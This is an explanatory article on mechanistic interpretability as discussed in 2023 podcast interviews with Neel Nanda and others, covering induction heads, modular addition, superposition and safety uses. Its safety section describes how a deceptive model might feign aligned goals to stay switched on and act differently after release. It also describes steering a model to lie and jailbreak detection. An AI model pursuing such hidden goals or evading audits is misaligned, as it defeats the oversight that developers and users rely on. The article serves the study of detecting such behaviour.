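# Mechanistic interpretability on the Future of Life Institute Podcast

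## What are these episodes, and what is mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms a trained neural network has learned. A neural network runs on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, rather than on rules that somebody wrote, as an ordinary program does. Its developers can measure how well it translates a sentence or labels a photograph, but they usually don't know how it does either. In February 2023 Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, gave two long interviews about it to the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

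The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from technologies such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the podcast's questions often turn to those risks. The last chapter of Nanda's first interview, for example, is about how AI safety research lowers the risk of human extinction. The host, Gus Docker, studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About* page for the show. He mostly asks questions as an interested outsider. Partway through the first conversation, he told Nanda that the job still sounded a bit abstract and asked what was on the screen all day.

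That conversation, the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023), came out on February 9 and lasts about 65 minutes. The institute's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) followed on February 16 and lasts about 62 minutes. A week later, the institute released *Neel Nanda on Math, Tech Progress, Aging, Living up to Our Values* (2023), a lightning round on other subjects.

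Two more of Docker's guests in 2023 talked about the insides of neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, appeared twice. *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* has a chapter on interpreting AI systems, and *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from November 3, closes with a rival to the approach Nanda described. Steve Omohundro, who had written a paper on provably safe AI with the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, was the guest on October 6. His episode, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, includes a chapter titled "Digital neuroscience."

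The written record of the Nanda interviews is incomplete. The institute's own pages for the two episodes have only the words "Coming soon" in place of a transcript. The podcast platform Zencastr has a machine transcript of the February 9 interview. It does not mark who is speaking, and it garbles names and technical terms. Chris Olah, a central figure in the field, becomes "Chris Oler," and trig identities become "triggered entities," but the meaning is rarely in doubt. For the February 16 episode, Zencastr, the institute and the podcast's hosting service offer only a short description and twelve chapter titles. Those titles show what Docker asked about, including whether AI models will resist interpretation and whether the research is moving fast enough, but not how Nanda answered. An account of Nanda's views at the time therefore has to rest on the February 9 interview, with help from one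 he gave the same month to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, which published a clean transcript.

Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge and then worked at the AI company Anthropic under Olah, one of its founders. He credits Olah with more or less founding the field, though he says this is debatable. By February 2023 Nanda was an independent researcher living on grants. On AXRP, Filan said Nanda was about to join the language model interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

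### Parameters, activations and training

Nanda's explanations require a little vocabulary, most of which he supplied himself. A network's parameters are a long list of numbers that determine exactly what it does. In the simplest kind of network, each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and multiplies it by a grid of parameters (a matrix). Suppose the input is (1, 2) and one unit, or neuron, has parameters 3 and −1. The neuron computes 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. It then usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero, and passes the answer to the next layer.

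That answer is an activation, one of the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input. The activations change with the input, while the parameters stay the same. Much of mechanistic interpretability is working out what the activations represent and what the parameters do to them.

Training produces the parameters. As Nanda described it to the Future of Life Institute, they start out as random numbers. The network receives a piece of data and makes a guess, perhaps about what a picture shows. It gets feedback on whether the guess was right, and the training program then nudges every parameter slightly toward values that would have given a better answer. After a very large number of repetitions, the parameters are good at the task, "by black magic," as Nanda joked. The procedure rewards correct answers whether or not a person could understand how the network reaches them.

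Inference comes after training, when somebody fixes the parameters and runs the network. It is much faster and cheaper than training, though not always easy. Nanda's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. He believed OpenAI had used hundreds to thousands of graphics processors to train it. He said an expensive processor of the time could hold perhaps 20 billion numbers. At that figure, just storing the finished model would take about nine processors. Researchers in Nanda's field generally work at the inference stage, on models that people already use.

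Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. A token may be a word or part of one; Nanda mentioned on AXRP that "nappies" splits into two. At each position in a text, the model scores every possible next token, and training raises the score of the one that actually followed. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In Nanda's example, which uses the host's name, if an article has already mentioned Gus Docker and "Gus" appears again, a competent model will give "Docker" a high score. Researchers have traced the small part of the network, or circuit, that makes this possible.

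### Knowing how

The Docker example also shows the field's goal. Anyone can check that a model completes the name correctly. Nanda defined his work to the Future of Life Institute as moving from knowing that a network is good at a task to knowing how it does the task. This matters because different methods can give the same answers. A network that adds numbers correctly might have memorized every sum it saw in training or learned a general rule, and nobody could tell which from its answers to those sums.

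On AXRP, Nanda compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, with names and structure that show what it is for. A compiler turns it into a binary, a string of machine instructions that does the same job but is nearly unreadable. Engineers can often work out the program's logic from the binary. The comparison may make the task look easier than it is, because a neural network, unlike a compiled program, never had readable source code. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether training produces something orderly enough to recover.

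Filan asked whether the aim was to understand the finished network or the process that had formed it. Nanda replied that it was almost entirely the finished network. He saw the core of the field as taking one saved copy of a model and understanding it, even if that took a great deal of time and effort. He expected this to make the history of training easier to follow. He also thought that some parts of a network might make sense only in light of that history. Like vestigial organs, these mechanisms would have been useful early in training and then lingered after something better replaced them. He knew of no actual case but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

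Nanda told the Future of Life Institute that mechanistic interpretability was a fairly niche, though growing, part of the large subfield of interpretability, and that most of his reasons for wanting to understand networks were reasons to support interpretability of any kind. He was drawn to the painstaking mechanistic approach because researchers fool themselves so easily. They can build an elegant theory about the special structure a model is detecting, then find that the model does exactly the same thing on random input.

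### Networks and brains

Docker suggested that Nanda might be doing for neural networks what neuroscientists have done for the brain by linking regions to speech or balance. Nanda called the analogy "okay" and accepted "digital neuroscience" as a reasonable label, but he thought that people greatly exaggerate the likeness between networks and brains, partly because of the word "neural."

Nanda gave two differences between artificial neural networks and brains. In a network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, while connections in the brain are sparse. A brain cell also generally either fires or does not, whereas how strongly a neuron in a network responds matters a great deal. Nanda warned that he was no neuroscientist and might well be wrong, and both contrasts are rougher than he made them sound. Many image-recognition networks connect each neuron only to a small patch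 of the previous layer, and brain cells can convey graded information by firing faster or slower. Still, the differences are a good reason not to assume that what holds for a brain will hold for a language model.

Networks are also easier to experiment on than brains. To study a living brain at close range, a scientist may have to cut it open and insert electrodes, at some risk to the patient and under the oversight of an ethics board. A network is a computer program, so Nanda could run it as often as he liked and save every intermediate number. He could also replace five entries in a vector partway through a calculation and see what changed in the output. Such changes are especially important because they test whether an activation helps to cause a behavior, whereas recording alone shows only that the two tend to occur together. Hendrycks, who disagreed with researchers in Nanda's field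 about much else, told the Future of Life Institute that full access to a network's components removes many of the barriers that brain research faces.

Full access is still far from understanding, though. Nanda knew each step of the program, even if a step was only multiplying an enormous vector by an even larger matrix, but what the steps did together was unsolved.

Docker also wondered whether networks were like alien beings. Nanda disliked the suggestion that they might be unknowable. He found them weird but thought they made sense given their constraints, which differ from a human programmer's. Programmers think in exact if-then rules, while a network multiplies and adds numbers that can take any value, so some methods that look bizarre to a person suit it well. Nanda said he meant only the calculations. He considered it a separate question whether a model has anything like an inner experience,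 and doubted that "inner experience" even meant anything when applied to a model.

### A place in AI safety

Nanda called AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI from doing serious harm, "kind of a mess," and he thought that was healthy for such a confusing problem. Much of AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers or users intend. He sorted the people working on alignment along two lines.

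One is how closely they tie their work to existing technology. Researchers in prosaic alignment ask how to align a human-level system built with today's methods, which in practice means studying large language models such as ChatGPT. Nanda put most mechanistic interpretability in this category. He contrasted it with the early writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the first to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He said much of that work pictured AI as an expected utility maximizer, an agent that gives every outcome a numerical value and always takes the action with the highest value on average, though he admitted he was caricaturing. He objected that many features of this picture do not match what researchers now know about deep learning, the technique behind modern networks, and that the field could have harmed itself by settling on it.

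Prosaic work is also a gamble, since future systems may differ from present ones in important ways. When Filan pressed Nanda on AXRP about whether findings from small models would hold for far more capable ones, Nanda said he was confused about this too and that there was not much data yet.

The other distinction is between empirical and conceptual research. Empirical researchers experiment on real models, sometimes very small ones. Conceptual researchers think through how an AI might become dangerous and what kinds of solution could work. Nanda praised some of the conceptual work, naming Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, but he thought it was hard to tell a true insight from an unfounded idea without feedback from the world. In his own work, he could have an idea about a model, write some code and soon learn whether he was wrong.

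This is a practitioner's account, and it favors his own area of work. Nanda was frank about that sort of bias, telling Docker that in forming his views on AI he had done much better at becoming confident than at making sure the views were true.

Docker asked whether the field needed a single paradigm, a shared foundation like the one quantum mechanics gives physicists. Nanda, who had been reading Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, doubted that even deep learning had one, given that "no one really knows what's going on." Mechanistic interpretability seemed to him to be converging on common methods, though with plenty of disagreement. He wanted researchers to share some standard for judging whether work was good, without all holding the same theory. His ideal was "maybe three robust paradigms" and a long tail of people trying to start their own. He considered aligning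 systems like GPT-4 by far the highest priority, but thought it should never be the whole field, because nobody should expect consensus about the dangers of a technology that does not yet exist.

Physics took decades or centuries to build its paradigms, and Docker worried that researchers might not have that long with AI. Nanda agreed that consensus comes slowly, often only when an older generation retires or dies, but he didn't think researchers had to wait for it. They could set out their ideas clearly, pull together other people's results and keep looking for flaws in one another's techniques until they had some that worked.

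## What have researchers found inside neural networks?

Nanda told the Future of Life Institute that he often thinks about a model in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the model detects, such as "this word is a noun" or "this is the second word in Eiffel Tower." A circuit is a part of the model that performs one identifiable computation. One of his examples was the circuit that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris." If the text calls for a city and a European landmark has just appeared, the circuit supplies the landmark's city. Researchers best understand circuits that do simpler jobs than this one.

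### Following a repeated name

One of them explains the Gus Docker example. It depends on attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the type of network used for most language models) that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. The main study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which Nanda co-authored, described two heads in different layers that work together. Suppose the text has just reached the second "Gus" and each word is a single token.

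1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "Docker" now also records that the previous token was "Gus."
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a position whose record matches the current token, "Gus." It finds "Docker" and raises that word's logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before scores become probabilities.

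The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw in training, so Olsson and colleagues used repeated strings of random tokens, which no model could have memorized, to identify induction heads. The rule can also mislead models. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

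An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot have one. One-layer models also gain little from a longer context, while deeper models use earlier text to predict later text much better, an ability called in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues altered the one-layer design so that a head could match on the previous token directly, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too.

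They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Across dozens of models, the heads and in-context learning emerged in the same short stretch of training. In small models, removing the heads sharply reduced in-context learning. The researchers did not run that test on their largest models, and they called the evidence for those models correlational. Nanda told AXRP that his colleagues had found the heads in every transformer they had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters, but finding a head does not show how much it contributes to in-context learning.

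*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling every induction head in language models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on made-up token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse, but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. They proved that its training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that only three of those account for the head's appearance.

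### Finding the parts responsible

A researcher who doesn't yet know where to look can start with direct logit attribution, which Nanda described to Docker as one of the simplest techniques in the toolkit. Each component of a transformer adds a vector to a running total. The model then compares the final total with a direction for each possible next token. Most models also rescale the total first, a step called normalization. If the researcher holds that scale fixed, the logit is a sum with one term for each component (leaving out any constant):

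logit(Docker) = (u · c₁ + u · c₂ + … + u · cₙ) / s

Here c₁ to cₙ are the components' outputs, u is the direction for "Docker," and s is the scale. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

In an example with invented numbers, u = (2, 1) and s = 2. If the starting vector for "Gus" is (1, 0), it contributes (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 1. An induction head with output (3, 2) contributes 4, and a layer of neurons with output (−1, −2) contributes −2. These add up to a logit of 3, with most of the support for "Docker" coming from the induction head. Nanda plots such results, coloring each component by how much it contributes to the "Docker" logit.

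The method measures only direct contributions. The earlier head, which marks "Docker" as the word after "Gus," might score close to zero, even though the induction head could not find "Docker" without it. Nanda presented the technique as a first step. Researchers usually go on to remove or replace components and see what changes.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda's other main example was a network that had learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Nanda (2024) said the paper this example comes from was his only one to inspire fan art and T-shirts.

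In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

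The network had learned to represent numbers as rotations. Nanda explained the idea to Docker with a 12-hour clock. The number 7 is seven-twelfths of a turn, or 210 degrees, and 8 is 240 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees. The full turn leads back to the starting point, which leaves 90 degrees, or three-twelfths of a turn, so 7 + 8 = 3 mod 12.

Multiplication and addition are enough to combine rotations. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and uses identities such as

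cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer. On the 12-hour clock, the score for answer c to the sum a + b would be cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12), where k is the frequency, or how many times the angle goes around the circle as the input goes from 0 to 12. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With one frequency, the correct answer barely wins. These are the scores for 7 + 8:

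| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With k = 1 alone, the best wrong answers score 0.87, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Adding k = 5 raises the best wrong score to 1 and the correct score to 2, because the two waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel at its neighbors. With 113 numbers, any single frequency would leave a much smaller gap, giving the best wrong answer about 0.998. The real network used five frequencies.

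Nanda and colleagues had several reasons to believe this account. A weighted sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

Because the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could go back and trace how it formed. The network spent roughly the first 1,400 passes memorizing answers. Over the next 8,000, the rotation circuit grew while performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes parameters toward smaller values, and between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes this removed the memorized answers. Performance on unseen sums jumped only at this stage. The change had been building up for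 most of the run, even though it looked sudden from outside. The researchers had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another team built on this result by explaining grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking," in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorizing after further training on too little data. The rotation method relies on Fourier features, which are waves like those in the table. Related features also appear in large language models doing arithmetic, according to several studies cited in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026).

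Still, networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks much like Nanda's often learn a different method for the same sums, sometimes with several imperfect copies of it running in parallel.

### A disputed explanation

Another project that Nanda described to Docker turned out to be a good test of his warning that researchers easily fool themselves.

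In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group composition. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another and can always be undone. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to give the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both.

They proposed that the networks used a general form of the rotation method. Each rearrangement becomes a matrix that moves points around in a space of several dimensions. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement, and the network scores each possible answer by how well it matches that combined matrix. Mathematicians call such a system a representation. In the main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When the researchers kept only that part, the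 loss fell by 70%. Nanda told Docker, with evident surprise, that a model had learned to work with a four-dimensional tetrahedron.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that check simple facts about the result, such as whether a particular object could be in a particular position. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and together the checks identify any rearrangement. A coset here is a set of rearrangements that share such a fact. Apart from a simple case that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fit their own account just as well.

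They also found a result that the matrix account did not explain. Their own account requires a neuron only to distinguish zero from any other value. When they changed the networks so that neurons kept the size of negative values instead of replacing them with zero, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. In their acknowledgments, they thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

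Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both accounts were incomplete. Each correctly described individual neurons, but neither showed precisely how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

Wu and colleagues set a stricter standard of proof. They reasoned that if an explanation captures how a network works, a program should be able to use it to prove a minimum accuracy faster than by testing all 14,400 pairs of inputs. When they tried this on 100 networks using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them, in about a third of the time that exhaustive testing took. Using the coset account, they could not guarantee an accuracy above zero for any network, though they noted that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. They also ran Stander's experiments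 on a network that the coset account could not fit and got similar results, so those experiments supported the account less strongly than they had seemed to. Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of the networks they had trained.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified network trained on every possible pair, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, one of the basic building blocks in Chughtai's account. This supports what Chughtai and Nanda had seen in individual neurons, but it doesn't show that their networks combined those neurons by the method they proposed.

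Nanda's warning therefore applied to his own work. He and his co-authors had checked their explanation in four ways and had still left out much of the mechanism, even though their networks, unlike language models, were small enough to run on every possible input.

### More features than dimensions

Language models pose another problem, because researchers don't know in advance which features to look for. Early on, many researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature. Some neurons do, but many respond to several unrelated things. In his 2024 talk, Nanda mentioned a neuron that responded to poetry, card games and poker.

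The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

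This arrangement makes the features interfere with each other. Neighboring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, for each neighbor. The reading for each of the two farther features is about −0.81. The network replaces negative values with zero, which removes the −0.81, and it can subtract a little from every reading to suppress the 0.31. These corrections work less well when several features are active at once, but if each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, any given pair is active together only 1% of the time.

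Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear" how much of this would carry over to real networks. But superposition would explain why reading a language model neuron by neuron works so badly. Nanda blamed superposition for the failure of one of his projects, which studied how models recall facts.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that spreads a model's activations over a much larger set of units and is trained to rebuild the originals from them. A penalty during training keeps most units at zero on any one input. Researchers hope that each remaining unit will correspond to one feature, although the training doesn't reward units that people can understand.

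By July 2024, researchers had applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Nanda said that "it kind of works," and was optimistic but did not consider the method proven. One unit responded both to unsafe code and to pictures of browser security warnings. Turning up another unit made Claude describe its physical form as the Golden Gate Bridge, which showed that the units could affect what a model did.

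The results in 2025 were mixed. In an Anthropic exercise that Nanda described to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, a team with a sparse autoencoder was the fastest to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. His own team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help recognize harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In March 2025 the team reported that detectors built from the autoencoder's features worked less well on new kinds of jailbreak than simple probes, which are classifiers trained directly on the activations. It then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

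The same month, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which uses similar features to map the steps from a prompt to an answer. When the company's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they saw features for Texas become active before the model answered "Austin." When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento." They had found, in a commercial model, a circuit much like the one Nanda had imagined for the Eiffel Tower. But they said that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

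### Soup or algorithm?

In the 2023 interview, Docker asked whether AI models might solve problems in ways too complex for people to understand. Nanda replied that the field could not yet tell "we aren't good enough" from "it's just impossible." He worried less about a brilliant but difficult algorithm than about there being no algorithm to find, only "a massive soup of statistical correlations" that happened to look like sophisticated behavior. A difficult algorithm would at least have a structure that simpler AI systems might help people work out.

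He was also less worried about strange circuits than about strange features. If researchers could tell what a model was representing, he would be fairly happy even if they couldn't follow every step in between. But he did not trust himself to recognize a concept nobody had thought of yet. As an example, he imagined a model trained in the late 1800s that reasoned in terms of quantum mechanics.

The later work gives him reasons for both hope and concern. Induction heads and modular addition show that training can produce real algorithms that nobody asked for. But many of the networks that learned modular addition ran several imperfect methods at once, and half of Wu's networks remained unexplained even though mathematicians completely understand the task.

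At the workshop in 2024, Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, asked Nanda whether advanced models would prove too messy to reason about. Nanda said that neither answer would greatly surprise him, but he expected models to contain both "an enormous stack of heuristics" and broad patterns that people could follow. Anyone who wanted to explain 99.9% of a model's performance would have to deal with a long tail of odd details, but someone who only wanted the main reasons for an answer might do much better.

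He later told 80,000 Hours that the ambition of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out," and compared the field to biology, which has learned a great deal about organisms without explaining everything in them. This doesn't show that models lack understandable structure. When a questioner at the 2024 workshop asked whether he had ever tried to disprove that networks are understandable, he said he didn't know how anybody could, because a failed attempt to understand one might just be "a skill issue" or might mean that there was nothing to understand.

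## Would understanding a network make it safer?

Near the end of the first interview, Docker asked how mechanistic interpretability could make an AI catastrophe less likely. Nanda began his answer with "partially I don't know." He said he enjoyed the work and was good at it, and he asked how understanding a powerful system that might have bad goals could "possibly not help." He liked this reason because it didn't depend on one fragile assumption. After several more caveats, he gave a narrower argument about deception.

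### When good behavior proves little

Developers mostly judge a model by giving it inputs and looking at its outputs. Nanda agreed that careful tests like these can reveal a lot. They work worst when two algorithms give the same answers, as memorization and the rotation method do on the sums a network saw in training. Inspecting the network's calculations might still distinguish them.

Nanda was worried about deceptive models, which behave as aligned models would while pursuing other goals. If a deceptive model and an aligned one give identical answers throughout a test, no analysis of those answers can show which is which. The deceptive model may act differently only after its release, when it is harder to stop. But if the two will ever behave differently in the same situation, something inside them must already differ, and Nanda hoped researchers could find it.

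The argument also requires researchers to know what deception looks like inside a network. Any two separately trained models differ in a vast number of parameters, and most of those differences have nothing to do with honesty.

Nanda explained why a model might deceive people using three conditions from Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The first is that the model has advanced capabilities, meaning it at least matches people in many important areas. The second is that it has goals and can make real plans to reach them. The third is that it has strategic awareness, for example awareness that it is a language model and that a company is training it.

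Money, power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Getting good ratings from its supervisors and staying switched on would therefore help a model that meets all three conditions reach its goals. If those goals differ from its supervisors' goals, pretending to share theirs may be the best plan. Nanda admitted that strategic awareness sounded like science fiction, but ChatGPT coherently described itself when he asked, and it wrote roughly usable code for training a model like itself. He did not expect AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, ever to deceive its operators, because he couldn't see it learning about the world beyond the board.

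Hendrycks thought arguments of this kind move too quickly from "power would be useful" to "the model will seek it." He told the Future of Life Institute in November 2023 that being a billionaire would be useful to him too, but that trying to become one would take a lot of time and be very risky. Training can give a model dispositions that work against seeking power, and he knew of no specific argument that the drive for power would overwhelm them.

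He still worried about deception, but for more ordinary reasons. AI agents in one of his team's studies had deceived others simply because it helped them reach their goals, and people who rate a chatbot's answers may reward it for saying agreeable things that are false. If he is right, looking inside models could be worthwhile even if no model ever plans to take over.

### From a weak check to a reliable one

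Nanda thought in early 2023 that if many researchers spent months studying a model like GPT-3, they would have "some shot" at noticing deception, which he considered unreliable but far better than nothing. With better methods, he thought, they could audit models reliably before release. He was also excited about helping people who invent alignment techniques. If they could examine the circuit behind a model's lies before and after applying a technique, they could learn whether it had made the model more honest or only harder to catch.

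Olah proposed a more exotic possibility called microscope AI. Developers would train a very capable model, never switch it on, and study its parameters to learn what it had discovered. People would gain the knowledge without letting a dangerous system act. Nanda called this "a fun, romantic image" and thought it unlikely, because AI that can act in the world would probably come first and be far more useful. He also suspected that building a system that could explain its ideas would be easier than extracting them from its parameters.

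Something similar has worked on a small scale. In 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a study, led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim, of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. The researchers found problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't, identified a concept the program was using, and built a course to teach it. The grandmasters, who included former world champions, felt they had learned something new. But AlphaZero was a working program, so this was not quite Olah's plan. Nanda said the work had been "a big pain" and that he knew of no other case in which researchers had extracted superhuman knowledge.

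### What has to be true

One of the assumptions Nanda named is that whatever matters for safety sits in a fairly small part of the network. Researchers had been most successful with behavior they could explain while ignoring most of the model, but he wondered whether they had merely picked convenient examples. He found it plausible that goals would have a "semi-localized, semi-explicit representation," and that deception would involve parts of the network that become active in social situations.

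Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about where a model stores a fact or behavior. In July 2025 Nanda gave Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, an example from David Bau's research group, which had changed a model so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model described taking trains to Rome, which suggested that the group had replaced the fact itself. Nanda thought the change might instead have overridden the old fact with a much stronger new one. Later work found that if somebody mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, such a model might also answer "Rome." Researchers could similarly believe they had removed a model's tendency to deceive when they had only overridden it.

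The methods also have to work on much larger models. A check that takes months of expert labor is hard to repeat for every release, and Nanda worried about explanations that would fail on more sophisticated systems. Hendrycks gave a reason for some optimism, saying that the internal representations of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, were fairly incoherent, while larger models had developed ones that matched human concepts. If so, concepts may be easier to find in larger models, even though circuits are harder to trace.

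Nanda still worried that understanding networks might mainly help companies build more powerful ones. There is some evidence for this. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by listing its contributions to AI performance, such as improvements to state space models (an alternative to transformers) that followed the discovery of induction heads. It also concedes that interpretability does not seem to be a major cause of AI's rapid progress. The worry is therefore reasonable, but the speedup so far looks relatively small.

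### Concepts first

Nanda pointed out that most of his argument supports any kind of interpretability, so it would apply equally to a quicker method than tracing circuits. Hendrycks thought he had such a method. In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-authored, described a "top-down" approach to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. He explained it to Docker a few weeks later.

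Representation engineering means reading and changing high-level concepts across a network's activations without first tracing circuits. Hendrycks said that honesty seemed to be a direction in the space of activations, with many neurons contributing to it, rather than something located in a particular neuron. If v is a direction of length 1 and a is a vector of activations, then v · a measures how far the activations point in that direction. Adding a multiple of v to a, or subtracting one, changes this value.

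Suppose, with invented numbers, that v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1). The reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 3v from a gives (0.2, −1.4), and the reading falls to −1. If v is the direction for truth, the model may now write something false. Hendrycks said his team could make models lie this way, and that it also had more sophisticated controls.

He compared mechanistic interpretability to neurobiology, and his own approach to psychology. Someone playing against a Go program thinks about Go strategy, not the machine code. He feared that building up from individual circuits would take too long, and doubted that understanding millions of neurons one by one would explain the whole system.

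The weakness of this approach is that finding a concept does not explain what the model does with it. A good liar, for example, also needs to keep track of the truth. Hendrycks conceded that there might be some "funny business" behind a representation, and proposed breaking representations into smaller and smaller parts to leave less room for it. That would bring his work closer to Nanda's. He also said lie detection needed to become more reliable, and he favored pursuing several lines of research.

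Hendrycks later criticized the field more bluntly. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) says it had "failed to provide insight into AI behavior" despite years of effort. This is too sweeping, because Anthropic's circuit tracing had already shown part of how Claude answered some questions, though that was still far from detecting a hidden goal.

### Proof instead of inspection

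The Future of Life Institute's October 6 episode with Omohundro is about *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a paper he had published the month before. It has chapters on proofs about language model behavior and on digital neuroscience. In the paper, he and Tegmark proposed that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety specification. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and one existing checker is only 300 lines of code. An AI that nobody trusts could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker.

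Tegmark and Omohundro thought that language models were "far too messy" for such proofs. Their way around this was to use neural networks for learning and ordinary programs for acting:

1. A network learns how to do a task.
2. A second AI, with full access to the network, works out what it has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code.
3. An AI proves that the code meets the specification.
4. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code without one.

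The second step is mechanistic interpretability, which they also called "artificial neuroscience." As a practice problem, they suggested having an AI recover the algorithm from a network that has learned to sort lists.

Their plan depends less than Nanda's on explaining the original network correctly, because the proof covers the new program, which is the one that actually runs. If the second AI misunderstands the original network, the new program may do the job badly, but the proof still holds. Under Nanda's plan, a deceptive network goes into use if an auditor misunderstands it.

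The plan has other difficulties. Researchers have struggled to explain even tiny networks that combine rearrangements, so rewriting a whole language model as readable code is a remote prospect. Somebody also has to define safety. Tegmark and Omohundro said it was quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they put off specifying "don't drive humanity extinct." AI has since become much better at proving theorems, but people still have to decide what those theorems should be about.

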